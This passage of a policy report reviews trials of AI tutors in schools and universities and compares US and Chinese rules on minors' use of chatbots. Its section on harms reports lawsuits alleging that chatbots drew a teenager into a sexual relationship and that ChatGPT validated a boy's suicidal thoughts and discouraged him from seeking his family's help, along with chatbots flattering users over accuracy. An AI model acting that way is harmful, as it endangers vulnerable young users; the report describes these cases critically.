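The students in that experiment were older than the Turkish pupils and had a different task, so the results do not contradict each other. How students used the chatbot may explain much of the difference. Students facing an unfamiliar topic have reason to ask for explanations, while pupils facing a page of exercises may just want the answers. Contractor and Reyes found tentative evidence of this. Students who mainly had AI draft their essays wrote better essays with it, but not when they later wrote without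 it. However, students chose how to use AI, so those who let it write for them may have differed from the start.

### Lessons that teachers planned

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial in Sierra Leone with 1,763 pupils aged 13 or older, in grades 7 and 8 at 12 schools. Within each school and grade, classes were randomly selected to use Gemini, Google's chatbot, in half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks. Teachers decided how pupils would use it. The teacher introduced the topic, pupils worked on it in pairs, sharing a device, and the class then discussed what they had learned. Gemini ran in a mode that guides pupils with questions and rarely gives them the solution.

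The classes with Gemini gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 60th. The confidence interval is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49. Google was testing its own product, but an outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, developed and administered the tests.

This is the most encouraging result so far for anyone who wants teenagers to have AI. The comparison is also useful for thinking about an age limit, because most pupils in the other classes probably had little access to chatbots elsewhere. Teachers in both groups had the same training, so training doesn't explain the result. But the classes with Gemini also got devices and a new lesson format with pair work, so the trial can't separate the chatbot's effect from that of the lessons built around it.

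Pupils who were already good at mathematics gained most. The reported figures imply a gain of about 0.45 standard deviations for a pupil who started one standard deviation above average, and about 0.06 for one who started one standard deviation below. Google and Fab AI regard this as a problem because they want to help weaker pupils. A country that wants AI researchers might see it differently, since the strongest pupils are the most likely to become researchers.

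Professors have had similar success with adults. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, let professors design AI tools for their own courses in subjects such as statistics and machine learning. Some built tutors that ask questions, and others built simulated clients for students to interview. Classes got their tool either immediately or a term later, at random. Across 7,200 students, the tools raised scores by 0.32 standard deviations on exams taken without AI. Professors who had just built a tool may also have taught with more enthusiasm that term, which would make the tools look more effective than they are.

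### Tools that students hardly used

Access to an AI tutor helps students much less when they can ignore it. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. The pupils, in grades 6 to 8 (about ages 11 to 14), were behind in mathematics and already attended short daily catch-up sessions. In randomly chosen grades, they spent these sessions on Khan Academy, a website with exercises and videos, where they could open an AI tutor called Khanmigo with one click. Khanmigo gives hints and asks questions but doesn't give answers.

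The programme raised scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, compared with the median gain of 0.10 that Li and colleagues cite for trials of school programmes generally. Earlier research on Khan Academy without AI suggests that the same amount of practice would have produced about the same gain, so Khanmigo may have added nothing. The trial had no group using Khan Academy alone, which would have tested this better.

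Nearly every pupil tried Khanmigo, but the typical pupil sent it a message on only a third of practice days. The typical pupil asked for its help in 17 per cent of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on a suggested question, and only 14.5 per cent included a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The software was free, and a teacher supervised the sessions in the room. Access led to some use, but very little of it was conversation that might teach a pupil much about mathematics or AI.

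The most negative result comes from *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, a study by Liu, Sweet and colleagues of 2,379 undergraduates at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025. The researchers randomly chose which of 30 instructors would add an AI tutor to their courses for a term. Final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in sections with the tutor than in other sections of the same course. Across all courses, they were 0.29 standard deviations lower, though this result is less certain.

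These losses are too big for the tutor alone to have caused. Bartanen (2026) points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that only about 15 per cent of the students with access to the tutor ever used it. If the whole average loss of 0.29 standard deviations had come from those students, each would have lost nearly two standard deviations, enough to fall from the middle of the class to the bottom 3 per cent. About 40 per cent of them had used the tutor in only one session.

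Something else must explain most of the difference. With 30 instructors, chance could have put stricter graders or duller courses in one group. Instructors may also have taught differently once they had a tutor to rely on, which would be a real effect of the programme but not of students using AI. Jennifer King Rice, the university's provost, gave a better summary than the headline figure when she told Palmer (2026), in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, that "we don't have clear findings from the study."

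| Trial | Age | Length | How students used AI | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, Turkey | About 14–17 | Four sessions | Freely, during practice | Marks 17% lower with the ordinary chatbot, little harm with the protective one |
| Google and Fab AI, Sierra Leone | 13 and over | 8 weeks | In lessons that teachers planned | +0.26 standard deviations |
| Oreopoulos and Low, Tennessee | About 11–14 | 2 school years | As optional help, seldom | +0.06 to +0.08 a year |
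| Li and colleagues, 19 universities | University students | 1 term or more | In ways their professors designed | +0.32 |
| Liu and colleagues, Maryland | University students | 1 term | As optional help, 15% ever | −0.29 to −0.37 |

The two clear gains came from courses in which teachers had planned how students would use AI. Tool design seems to matter too, because the Turkish pupils did worse only with the chatbot that would give them answers. At Maryland, only two instructors ended the term with the tutor set to guide students instead of answering directly. The trials also measured different outcomes. Li and colleagues counted only exams taken without AI, while course grades at Maryland could include homework, which students in either group could have done with ChatGPT. With so few trials in such different places, nobody can say how much each of these factors contributed to the results.

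A country that barred minors only from AI companions could still allow tools like these. Pupils could lose more under a ban on general-purpose chatbots, depending on whether schools could still use them under a teacher's supervision, as in Sierra Leone. Estonia's AI Leap is testing similar supervised use with older pupils.

### Children under twelve

Chris Agnew, who directs Stanford's research hub on AI in education, says in Getting Down to Facts' *Q&A* that there is very little research on AI in early childhood but a lot on university students.

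In *Access is Not Enough*, Robinson, Gormley and colleagues report two trials in which American elementary pupils (usually aged 5 to 11) had time set aside to use an AI program that teaches reading. Nearly half of those who worked on their own never opened it, and the others averaged two to five minutes a week. When an adult sat with the children and encouraged them, weekly use rose by one to four minutes, but their reading did not improve. Five minutes a week is too little to give children a head start in AI, so these trials provide little evidence about the effects of heavier use.

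### Skill with AI and knowledge of how it works

A few studies examine the outcomes closest to expertise. In *Does AI Change How Students Learn?*, rojasc, a university teacher, compares two sections of the same course over a semester, one with access to AI and one without. Students with AI came to use it less for complete answers and more for editing, and they more often caught its errors. They also said they were more likely to choose a career that involves a lot of AI, but their grades were no better.

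The career result fits the early-exposure argument and resembles how Maryland's high school courses drew teenagers into computer science. But the participants were adults in two classes describing their plans. Someone who intends to use AI heavily at work may be planning to work in marketing rather than to build language models.

Five of the classes in Li and colleagues' trial used AI partly to teach students about AI, but Li and colleagues did not test what the students learned about it. Of the students who said in the survey at the end what they valued about the tools, 2.8 per cent mentioned getting better at using AI, for instance by learning how different prompts change the result, and nearly half mentioned practice and exam preparation.

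Lessons about AI teach how it works more directly. *Integrating Ethics and Career Futures with Technical Learning to Promote AI Literacy for Middle School Students* (2023), by Helen Zhang, Irene Lee and colleagues, describes a workshop for American pupils aged about 11 to 14. Afterwards, most pupils had a general understanding of ideas such as supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples, and could explain how bias gets into such a system. The study shows that children this age can learn these ideas. It had no comparison group and did not follow the pupils into later courses, so it does not show that learning them early produces more experts. Schools can also teach many of these ideas with paper, simple programs or a demonstration by the teacher, without giving pupils their own chatbot accounts.

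Future AI experts also need to know how to program, and chatbots may make that harder to learn. Walker and colleagues describe a study of Canadian undergraduates in which beginners had AI generate complete programs. The students did well on the task but showed limited understanding of the program or the ideas behind it. Teenagers who let a chatbot do their programming homework run the same risk. A tutor that gave them hints might improve their understanding.

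### Can people who start at 18 catch up?

Every adult who is good at using chatbots today learned as an adult or in late adolescence, because ChatGPT came out only in November 2022. Many seem to have learned the basics quickly. In *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence* (2023), Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 professionals with degrees, including marketers, grant writers and managers, short writing tasks like those in their jobs. A randomly chosen half got access to ChatGPT between the first task and the second. On the second task, this half took 40 per cent less time on average than the other half, and the quality of their work was 18 per cent higher.

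The participants in this experiment gained a lot from a chatbot within a single session, so a country probably does not need to teach basic chatbot skills at 12. But the experiment did not compare them with anyone who had years of practice, and writing a press release is an easy test. People who run several AI agents on a long programming project may need skills that take much longer to learn.

Getting good results also takes judgement about when to trust the chatbot, which practice in writing prompts may not teach. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues showed this with management consultants in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023). They designed one business problem so that GPT-4, then the leading model, would tend to give a plausible wrong answer. About 84 per cent of the consultants without AI got it right, compared with 70 per cent of those given AI alone and 60 per cent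 of those given AI and a short training in how to use it. Newer models would probably solve that problem, but they make mistakes on harder ones.

People who know a subject should be better at catching such mistakes. This fits the findings that pupils in Sierra Leone who knew more mathematics learned more from Gemini, and that the Canadian beginners did not understand programs AI had written for them. If AI's usefulness depends on subject knowledge, a 14-year-old who spends her time on mathematics may be better prepared to use AI at 18 than one who spends it on chatbots.

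Some evidence points the other way. Walker and colleagues cite an experiment in which American college students who were better at prompting AI and at filtering and checking its output learned the most from it. Early practice might build those skills, but some of them, especially checking, may depend on general knowledge and reading ability. None of these studies compares the effect of years of chatbot use with that of knowing the subject.

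People who start late may also have better teachers than earlier generations did. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students, mostly aged 18 to 23, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor. The AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on material from the GRE, an entrance test for graduate schools. If an 18-year-old can get tutoring that good whenever she wants it, she should find it easier to catch up, in AI as in other subjects.

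A direct test would compare people who first used chatbots at 12 with people who first used them at 18, after both groups had received the same training as adults. Researchers could start with tasks such as finding errors in a chatbot's answers or building a small AI system. They would need a natural experiment, such as a change in school rules, to rule out selection effects.

### How long skill with a tool lasts

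A ten-year-old in 2026 will finish a first degree around 2038, so what she learns now has to remain useful for about twelve years to help her at work. The tools changed even during the trials. Google replaced the Gemini model six weeks into the Sierra Leone trial. During the Tennessee trial, Khan Academy changed Khanmigo from an icon that pupils had to click into a window that opened by default.

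Techniques for getting better answers from AI can become outdated quickly. In 2022, Kojima, Gu and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that adding "Let's think step by step" to a question raised a model's accuracy on one set of arithmetic problems from 18 to 79 per cent. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem in steps before it answers, and the company now tells developers that such models don't need the instruction. A pupil who learned the technique when it was new had a little over two years before the leading models made it unnecessary.

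The limits on how much text a chatbot can read at once have changed even faster. At its launch, ChatGPT could use only about 3,000 words of a conversation, so people learned to cut long documents into pieces. Fifteen months later, Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could handle more than 700,000 words at once. Children who learn the quirks of a 2026 chatbot may have the same problem as the children in Peru who became good at using a laptop that few workplaces would ever have.

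Opponents of age limits can reply that children also learn habits that do not depend on a particular product. A teenager who has found a made-up source in a chatbot's answer may check sources for the rest of her life. She may learn to say exactly what she wants, to break a large job into parts, or to notice when she has accepted an explanation without understanding it. These skills should remain useful when the models change, and some may become more valuable as people give AI longer tasks that are harder to check.

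This is a better argument for early use than familiarity with today's products, and it may well be right. But teachers have long taught pupils to check sources and explain their reasoning, using books, experiments and each other's mistakes. The case for an age limit depends on whether using chatbots before 18 adds something to those habits that an adult could not learn in a few months. The Turkish trial suggests that pupils who use chatbots unsupervised can also learn the opposite habit of taking the answer and moving on.

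## Age limits on AI in the United States and China

Most American and Chinese rules on minors and AI let teenagers use chatbots for schoolwork and restrict chatbots that act as friends, partners or relatives. But many teenagers use the same product for both schoolwork and companionship, and some rules define the restricted chatbots broadly enough to cover ChatGPT.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Effect on under-18s |
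|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act, US Congress | A bill. A committee sent an amended version to the full Senate in May 2026 | Would bar them from AI companions |
| AB 1064, California | Vetoed in October 2025 | Would have barred them from companion chatbots capable of certain harms |
| SB 243, California | In force since January 2026, but SB 1119 removes its duties towards minors | Reminders to take a break, and limits on sexual material |
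| SB 1119, California | Signed in September 2026. Main duties start in July 2027 | Time limits and other design rules, without a ban |
| S 9051, New York | Signed in October 2026. Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Bars twelve kinds of "unsafe" chatbot feature |
| Interim measures on human-like AI, China | In force since July 15, 2026 | Bar virtual partners and relatives. Under-14s need a parent's consent for other human-like companions |

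### The GUARD Act

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, and 19 senators from both parties introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. The first version would have required all AI chatbot users to open an account and prove their age. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, said it could have applied to nearly every chatbot or AI search tool. The amended text of the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025) requires accounts and age checks only for AI companions. By late October 2026, Congress had done little to regulate AI, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

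The amended bill defines a companion as a chatbot that simulates a lasting relationship or an emotional interaction. It must also either (1) keep expressing affection or respond to the user's emotional disclosures, or (2) keep up a persona and present itself as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity. Suppose a 15-year-old using a general-purpose chatbot for chemistry help tells it that her parents are divorcing. A chatbot that briefly suggested talking to a relative would probably fall outside the definition, but one that replied affectionately for weeks might not. A company could avoid the problem by changing how its chatbot answers or by checking every user's age.

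Under the bill, parents could not permit a child to use an AI companion. Companies would face penalties of up to $250,000 per violation, and the bill would also create criminal offences for chatbots that draw minors into sexual conversations or urge them towards suicide or violence. Two members of the House of Representatives introduced a matching bill in April 2026, according to the Office of Congressman Blake Moore's *Congressman Blake Moore Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Companion Chatbots* (2026). In June, Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced a different bill, the SAFE KIDS Act, which focuses more on privacy and parental control, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026).

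### California's three attempts

Newsom signed SB 243 on the day he vetoed AB 1064. The law, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". It exempts bots used only for things like customer service, productivity or technical help, as well as limited video-game characters and simple voice assistants. ChatGPT does much more than that, so the law probably covers it. The duties towards minors are light. A company that knows a user is under 18 must disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to prevent sexual material.

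AB 1064 was much stricter. It would have let a company offer a companion chatbot to a child only if the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of six kinds of behaviour, according to AGORA's *CA AB 1064 September 2025 (Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act)* (2025). These included encouraging self-harm, engaging in sexual conversations and putting agreement with the user ahead of accuracy. No company can promise that a language model will never flatter a child. Opponents led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, gave the example of a teenager with an eating disorder who asks a chatbot how to lose weight. They argued that the company could be liable for the answer even though it had no way to know about the disorder. In a letter quoted in the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025), they said the bill would ban minors from general-purpose AI and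 put California's students at a disadvantage.

Critics of AB 1064 were right that its standard was nearly impossible to meet, but companies could have avoided it. The bill covered only chatbots that did all three of the following: remembered earlier conversations to personalise later ones, asked unprompted questions about feelings, and kept up a dialogue about personal matters. A company could have switched off the unprompted questions for minors and gone on helping them with homework. The total ban that Newsom feared would have happened only if companies had found it easier to exclude minors than to change the product.

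In his veto message he promised a new bill, and on September 10, 2026 he signed SB 1119. The legislature called it Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a California 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 and whose parents blame ChatGPT. OpenAI supported the law (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*), as did legislators of both parties. The state senate had passed an earlier version 39 to 0 (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026, *SB 1119 (Padilla)*).

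The final text of *SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) limits a child by default to one hour of chatting at a time and two hours a day. The default settings also turn off push notifications and most memory of earlier conversations. Only a parent can change these settings, and a parent can block a child under 16 altogether. Companies must take reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from claiming to be conscious, simulating romantic interest in a child, praising the child excessively or encouraging reliance on it for emotional support. They must also assess the risks to children before releasing a new chatbot, and large companies must pay for independent audits from 2029.

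A limit of two hours a day allows more than 700 hours a year, far more than pupils in Tennessee or Sierra Leone spent with their AI tutors. A teenager could learn a great deal about AI in that time.

If a chatbot detects a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, the law requires the company to either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or connect the child directly to a crisis line. This is less strict than Lecher's account, which says companies will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The law also seems to leave a six-month gap in protections for minors. It deletes SB 243's duties towards minors, and California laws normally take effect on January 1, but most of the replacement duties start on July 1, 2027. SB 243's rules on suicidal users, which protect people of all ages, stay in force.

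### New York's twelve features

New York regulates what chatbots do with minors but lets minors use chatbots that comply. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe" features. Some are plainly dangerous, such as promoting self-harm or telling a child to keep conversations secret. Others are common in ordinary chatbots, including flattering the user, offering personal opinions, and remembering personal matters from an earlier session.

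The law applies to almost any generative AI system that holds a conversation, including general-purpose chatbots as well as companions. It exempts customer service, internal business tools, and research or technical tools that cannot discuss anything else, but it has no general exemption for schools. A company that removes the twelve features for everyone does not have to check anyone's age. To keep them for adults, it must check users' ages and may not simply accept a user's claim to be an adult. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

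Restricting some of these features could affect learning. A chatbot may not state or imply that it has a professional relationship with a minor or a role as an authority figure, so one that calls itself a pupil's physics teacher might break the law. A tutor that remembers what a pupil found hard last week might also be illegal if a court counts that as a matter "personal to the user". Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told the Associated Press that several categories are broad or undefined. The attorney general can clarify them through regulations, and an explicit exception for teaching would remove much of the risk to learning.

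### The companies' own limits

AI companies set minimum ages too. At the end of 2025, Americans could use ChatGPT and Google's Gemini from age 13, though ChatGPT users under 18 needed a parent's permission. Google also offered Gemini to younger children through accounts that their parents managed. Anthropic required users of Claude to be at least 18. Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with them in November 2025.

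Users can easily evade these limits when a company only asks for a date of birth. OpenAI also estimates users' ages, and may move someone who seems to be under 18 to a version with less sexual and violent material. Anthropic's rule is close to the ban on general-purpose chatbots that opponents of age limits fear, but researchers cannot use it to learn what such a ban would do, because a 15-year-old can use a competitor's chatbot instead.

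### China teaches AI and restricts it

China's government wants the country to lead in AI, and it has banned some AI companions for minors nationwide, which the US Congress has not done. Five agencies issued the rules in April 2026. One was the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). The government evidently did not think the rules would endanger its economic aims. The policy also encourages AI companions for elderly people, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026).

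Besides the ban on virtual partners and relatives, companies must offer a mode for minors that limits time and alerts guardians, and must remind users of all ages to take a break after two hours. The rules do not cover learning and education services, work assistants or research tools, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. A Chinese 15-year-old can therefore still use a general-purpose chatbot for mathematics.

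The largest companies removed more than the rules required. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* reports that Doubao and Qwen, China's two most popular AI apps, gave users about ten days' notice before shutting down user-created characters. Adults lost theirs too, including some modelled on dead relatives. Both apps kept their general assistants. Doubao's owner sent users to Maoxiang, a companion app whose mode for minors has only four characters: a physics teacher, a homework helper, an English teacher and a tutor in classical Chinese. China's rules thus still allow children the kind of characters that New York's law may forbid.

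Enforcement has been uneven. Maoxiang's privacy policy says only that the app "may" check ages, and minors can register with an adult's identity number or phone. Smaller apps kept running after the big ones shut down their characters, so some users may have moved to products with weaker safeguards.

China's schools are adding AI lessons. Beijing has required at least eight hours a year since autumn 2025, starting with six-year-olds. The education ministry's May 2025 guidelines bar primary pupils from using open-ended AI generators on their own but encourage older pupils to study how such systems work. Like Estonia, China is more cautious with younger children than with teenagers. Since September 2021 it has also restricted minors' online gaming to between 8 and 9 p.m. on Fridays, weekends and public holidays.

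China's example shows that a country can seek leadership in AI while teaching the subject to children and restricting some of their uses of it. It is too early to tell whether the combination works, because the companion rules are five months old and the first children to start at six under Beijing's new timetable are now about seven.

Even the older gaming limits have uncertain effects. David Zendle and colleagues used records of about 7 billion hours of play to study an earlier version from 2019, which allowed minors 90 minutes on most days. They reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2023 that heavy gaming had not fallen. Their records did not separate children from adults, so the study could have missed a fall among children.

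### What each policy would interrupt

A ban on AI companions, a ban on general-purpose chatbots, supervised use in schools and design rules would affect different links in the chain from a child's access to AI to a country's advantage. None directly changes how many experts emigrate or how many a rival country trains, so the table compares their effects on the other four links.

| Policy | Access leads to use | Use leads to user skill | User skill leads to expertise | A later start cannot make up the loss |
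|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on companions | Cut for companions only | Mostly intact, since pupils can practise on other chatbots | Intact | Matters little, because little practice is lost |
| Ban on general-purpose chatbots | Cut, except for children who evade the ban | Cut until 18 | Pupils can still learn mathematics and programming, but without a chatbot's help | Matters most, because practice may start years later |
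| Supervised school access | Limited to lessons | Intact, and perhaps stronger if teachers plan the work | Depends on whether schools teach how AI works | Matters somewhat for pupils who would have practised more at home |
| Design rules without an age ban | Mostly intact, with less time or fewer features | Mostly intact | Intact | Matters little |

Children would still get some practice if a country banned general-purpose chatbots at home but allowed supervised access at school. The country could also add programming courses to any of the four options. A complete ban on general-purpose chatbots, combined with no teaching about AI in school, would harm future expertise the most. Neither the amended GUARD Act nor the laws in California, New York and China require that combination.

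### Evidence that chatbots harm minors

The most serious evidence comes from lawsuits. Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024. She alleges that he had formed a romantic and sexual relationship with one of its characters. Adam Raine's parents allege that over several months ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from seeking his family's help and gave him information about methods. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports on Juliana, a girl in Colorado who started using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year.

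These are allegations, and no trial has tested most of them. OpenAI denies that it caused Raine's death. Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others, so no court will decide what caused those deaths. The number of deaths among chatbot users is also weak evidence by itself that chatbots raise the risk of suicide. More than 2,000 Americans aged 10 to 19 die by suicide in a typical year, and over half of teenagers use chatbots, so many of those who die will have used one even if chatbots have no effect.

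The conversations themselves are better evidence. If a chatbot discouraged a suicidal boy from telling his parents, that was dangerous whether or not he would have lived otherwise. Such failures also have a known technical cause. According to AB 1064's findings, which cite research and companies' own statements, safety measures work less well in long conversations and when users express distress indirectly. This supports limits on session length, like those in SB 1119, more directly than it supports a complete ban.

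Raine's case also shows a weakness in laws that cover only companion chatbots. According to his parents' lawsuit, he first used ChatGPT for schoolwork. A law limited to products marketed as companions would not have covered his use. According to the legislature's analysis of AB 1064, the bill's definition would have covered the version of ChatGPT he used, because that version simulated a sustained human relationship. Such a broad definition also makes it less clear what a homework helper may do.

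Governments and families have continued to sue AI companies. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that its chatbot hurt children and deceived adults. Character.AI declared bankruptcy the same month (Futurism, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, 2026). The company had faced several lawsuits over minors' deaths, but it also no longer offered teenagers open-ended chats and faced larger competitors. Its bankruptcy is therefore only weak evidence about how much harm its product did.

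The lawsuits concern a common activity. By May 2025 nearly three-quarters of American teenagers had tried AI companions and more than half used them regularly, according to the nonprofit Common Sense Media, which sponsored AB 1064. About a third of users had had a bad experience, such as feeling uncomfortable with something the chatbot did. In a Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, according to 404 Media's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). But about 93 per cent of all participants had at least one strong in-person friendship.

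Lonely people may turn to AI for company, or companions may make people lonelier by taking time away from friends. Both could be true, and researchers cannot separate the two effects with a single survey. In 2025 Cathy Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI ran a four-week trial in which they assigned 981 adults to different kinds of conversation with ChatGPT. People who used it more were lonelier at the end, but participants chose how much to use it, so, as in the surveys, loneliness may have led to heavier use. A randomised trial of companions among teenagers would be more informative, though hard to justify ethically if the researchers expected serious harm.

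Some evidence suggests that chatbots also help young people. Just Security cites a study in a JAMA journal in which nearly one in five American adolescents and young adults had asked chatbots for mental health advice, and about 92 per cent of those found it helpful. People can find bad advice helpful, especially from a chatbot that agrees with them. But a strict ban could take away something valuable from a teenager with nobody else to ask, and crisis lines and school counsellors are harder to reach late at night.

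The evidence justifies rules against sexual conversations, encouragement of self-harm and designs that make children dependent, because the harm is severe and these features have little educational value. The evidence for barring minors from every general-purpose chatbot is much weaker.

### Age checks and privacy

Every age limit needs some method of age assurance, from asking for a birth date to checking a passport. The GUARD Act would allow government identification, age information from a bank or app store, or another commercially reasonable method, but not a birth date alone. Existing companion accounts would freeze on the day the law took effect, and users would have to prove they were adults to regain access, so much of the burden would fall on adults.

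Collecting identity documents is risky. In October 2025 Discord, a messaging service, disclosed that hackers had obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents, many of which had been sent to appeal a decision about the user's age. The GUARD Act requires companies to collect as little data as possible and delete it when they no longer need it, which reduces the risk but does not remove it.

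Estimating age from a face requires no identity documents but is less accurate than checking them. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that the best software was off by an average of about three years on one large set of photographs. With that error, a system that admits everyone who looks 18 or older will admit many 16-year-olds. If it admits only people who look 21 or older, many adults will have to prove their age another way.

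States have found some ways to reduce the privacy risk of age checks. California lets a company use age information that a phone's operating system already holds, or skip age checks and give all users the protections for children. New York requires companies to offer more than one method, including at least one that needs no government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company. These are good designs because data are safest when the chatbot company never receives them. They may be easier to evade than a passport check, but a rule that stops most 12-year-olds can still be useful even if some 17-year-olds get around it.

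### Speech, parents and unequal access

EFF argues that even the narrower GUARD Act causes serious problems for free speech and parental choice. American courts may partly agree. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, but in 2025 it let Texas require age checks on pornography sites. Rules against sexual chatbots resemble the Texas law, while a ban on friendly conversation looks more like the video game law. In May 2025 the judge in Garcia's case refused to dismiss it on free-speech grounds, as she was not prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

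Parental controls would respect families' choices, and ITIF prefers them to bans. They help least when parents do not know what their child is doing or do not have time to set the controls. California's solution keeps the strictest settings in place until a parent changes them. This protects children with less involved parents, but a keen 15-year-old with such parents will have less time with AI than a classmate whose parents lift the limit. This is a mild version of the inequality that the R Street Institute fears bans would cause. Schools could reduce it by giving pupils supervised time that does not count towards the limit, if the law allowed it.

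The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* makes a related complaint, that New York's bill would deprive minors of education and technological literacy. The trials of AI tutors suggest that a badly designed rule could reduce pupils' learning somewhat, because two of the best results came from chatbots that teachers or professors had built into their courses. But those chatbots did not need to flatter anyone or pretend to be a friend, so the objection is much stronger against a ban on general-purpose chatbots than against a ban on virtual girlfriends.

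Some supporters of age limits, such as the Institute for Family Studies, answer that protecting children will help the country compete. In China, Zhang Linghan, who heads an institute of AI law in Beijing, warned that dependence on AI companions can weaken young people's social skills, according to Sixth Tone. In a 2025 Chinese survey of more than 8,500 minors, over a fifth tended to depend on AI rather than think for themselves. It is reasonable to worry that these children will learn less, but no one has shown that companions reduce the number of future experts. The safety case for age limits is stronger without this claim, because preventing a child's death or sexual exploitation is a sufficient reason to act.

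### When competitiveness would outweigh safety

To argue that lost expertise outweighs the benefits of a safety rule, opponents would have to show that the rule makes many children use AI much less, that these children are less likely to become experts even after they gain access as adults, and that the country falls behind its rivals as a result. They would also have to show that the government could not make up the loss more cheaply by other means.

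In the earlier invented example, delaying children's first use of all AI until 18 left the country with 80 fewer experts. A ban on AI companions would still let those children use general-purpose chatbots. If companions accounted for a twentieth of the gain from early AI use, which seems high for romantic and social chat, the ban would result in 4 fewer experts.

Programming courses could replace these experts. If every 1,000 extra course-takers produced one AI expert, a rate that is also invented, the country would need 4,000 extra course-takers. At Maryland's rate of take-up, that would mean offering a course to about 65,000 students who did not have one. This would take money and teachers, but states have added such courses before for other reasons.

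China's rules also weaken the claim that the United States would fall behind by restricting AI companions. If both countries bar minors from virtual partners and lose the same share of future experts, neither gains an advantage. This reasoning does not apply to general-purpose chatbots, which China has not banned for minors. If the United States barred all minors from ChatGPT, it would take a risk that its main rival has avoided, though the risk might be small if people who start at 18 catch up quickly.

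Safety rules should also have to meet a standard. Nobody has yet measured whether the laws in California, New York or China reduce self-harm or loneliness, and a ban could push some teenagers to small apps with no safeguards. Legislators could require companies to give researchers data on minors' use from before and after a rule takes effect. The New York and California laws differ and start six months apart, which will soon create a natural experiment. But teenagers' mental health changes for many reasons and deaths are rare, so researchers would probably learn more from records of risky conversations than from death rates.

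### Rules on use and rules on development

A rule about who may use a chatbot doesn't stop a company from training the model behind it. The company can offer the same model to adults, businesses and laboratories, and use different instructions and filters for a 14-year-old. A limit on the computing power used to train a model, however, could directly slow the development of more capable AI. People who treat both as "AI regulation" make a child-safety law look much more harmful to national leadership than it is.

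The GUARD Act makes this distinction explicit. The attorney general could write regulations to carry it out, but could not regulate the development or general operation of AI beyond what the bill covers. Moore, who sponsors the House version, says the country's AI agenda should "seek to innovate and break barriers" and also protect children. The Chinese companies behind Doubao and Qwen have already made this distinction in practice. They removed custom characters within days and kept running their general assistants.

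Laws about children's use of AI can also affect AI for adults. The Computer & Communications Industry Association argued that AB 1064 would break the technology behind products for adults because a chatbot depends on its underlying model. This is overstated, since companies already run different versions for teenagers, but building and testing those versions costs money. SB 1119 requires a risk assessment before a company releases a substantially modified chatbot, which could delay some releases in California. In New York, a court could order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. If the company had used that data to train its main model, the order could affect that model too.

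ITIF counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and warns that following different rules in every state would be expensive. This is a better competitiveness argument than the one about future experts, because companies would face these costs now. It is also easier to address, because Congress could set one national standard for minors' use without deciding how companies may develop AI. Small companies could also get more time to comply. California, for example, has exempted companies with revenue under $500 million from its audits until 2032.
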